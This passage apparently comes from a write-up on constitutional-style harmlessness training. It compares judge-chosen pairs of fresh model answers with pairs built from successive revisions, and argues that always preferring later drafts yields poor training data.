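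Bai and colleagues, Zhang, and *Beyond Preferences* avoided the first problem by having a judge choose between two new answers from the trained model. These pairs also match what the model writes after the supervised stage, whereas the first drafts come from a model that had not yet learned to avoid harm. The judge can still be wrong, but this method doesn't rely on the later text being better.

Four rounds would produce five drafts and so ten pairs per prompt, but most of the extra pairs would be poor training data. The first answer about grocery theft is clearly worse than any of its revisions, but it is much less clear that the fourth revision is better than the third. A pipeline that always labelled the later draft as better would teach the model to leave out any mention of the law.
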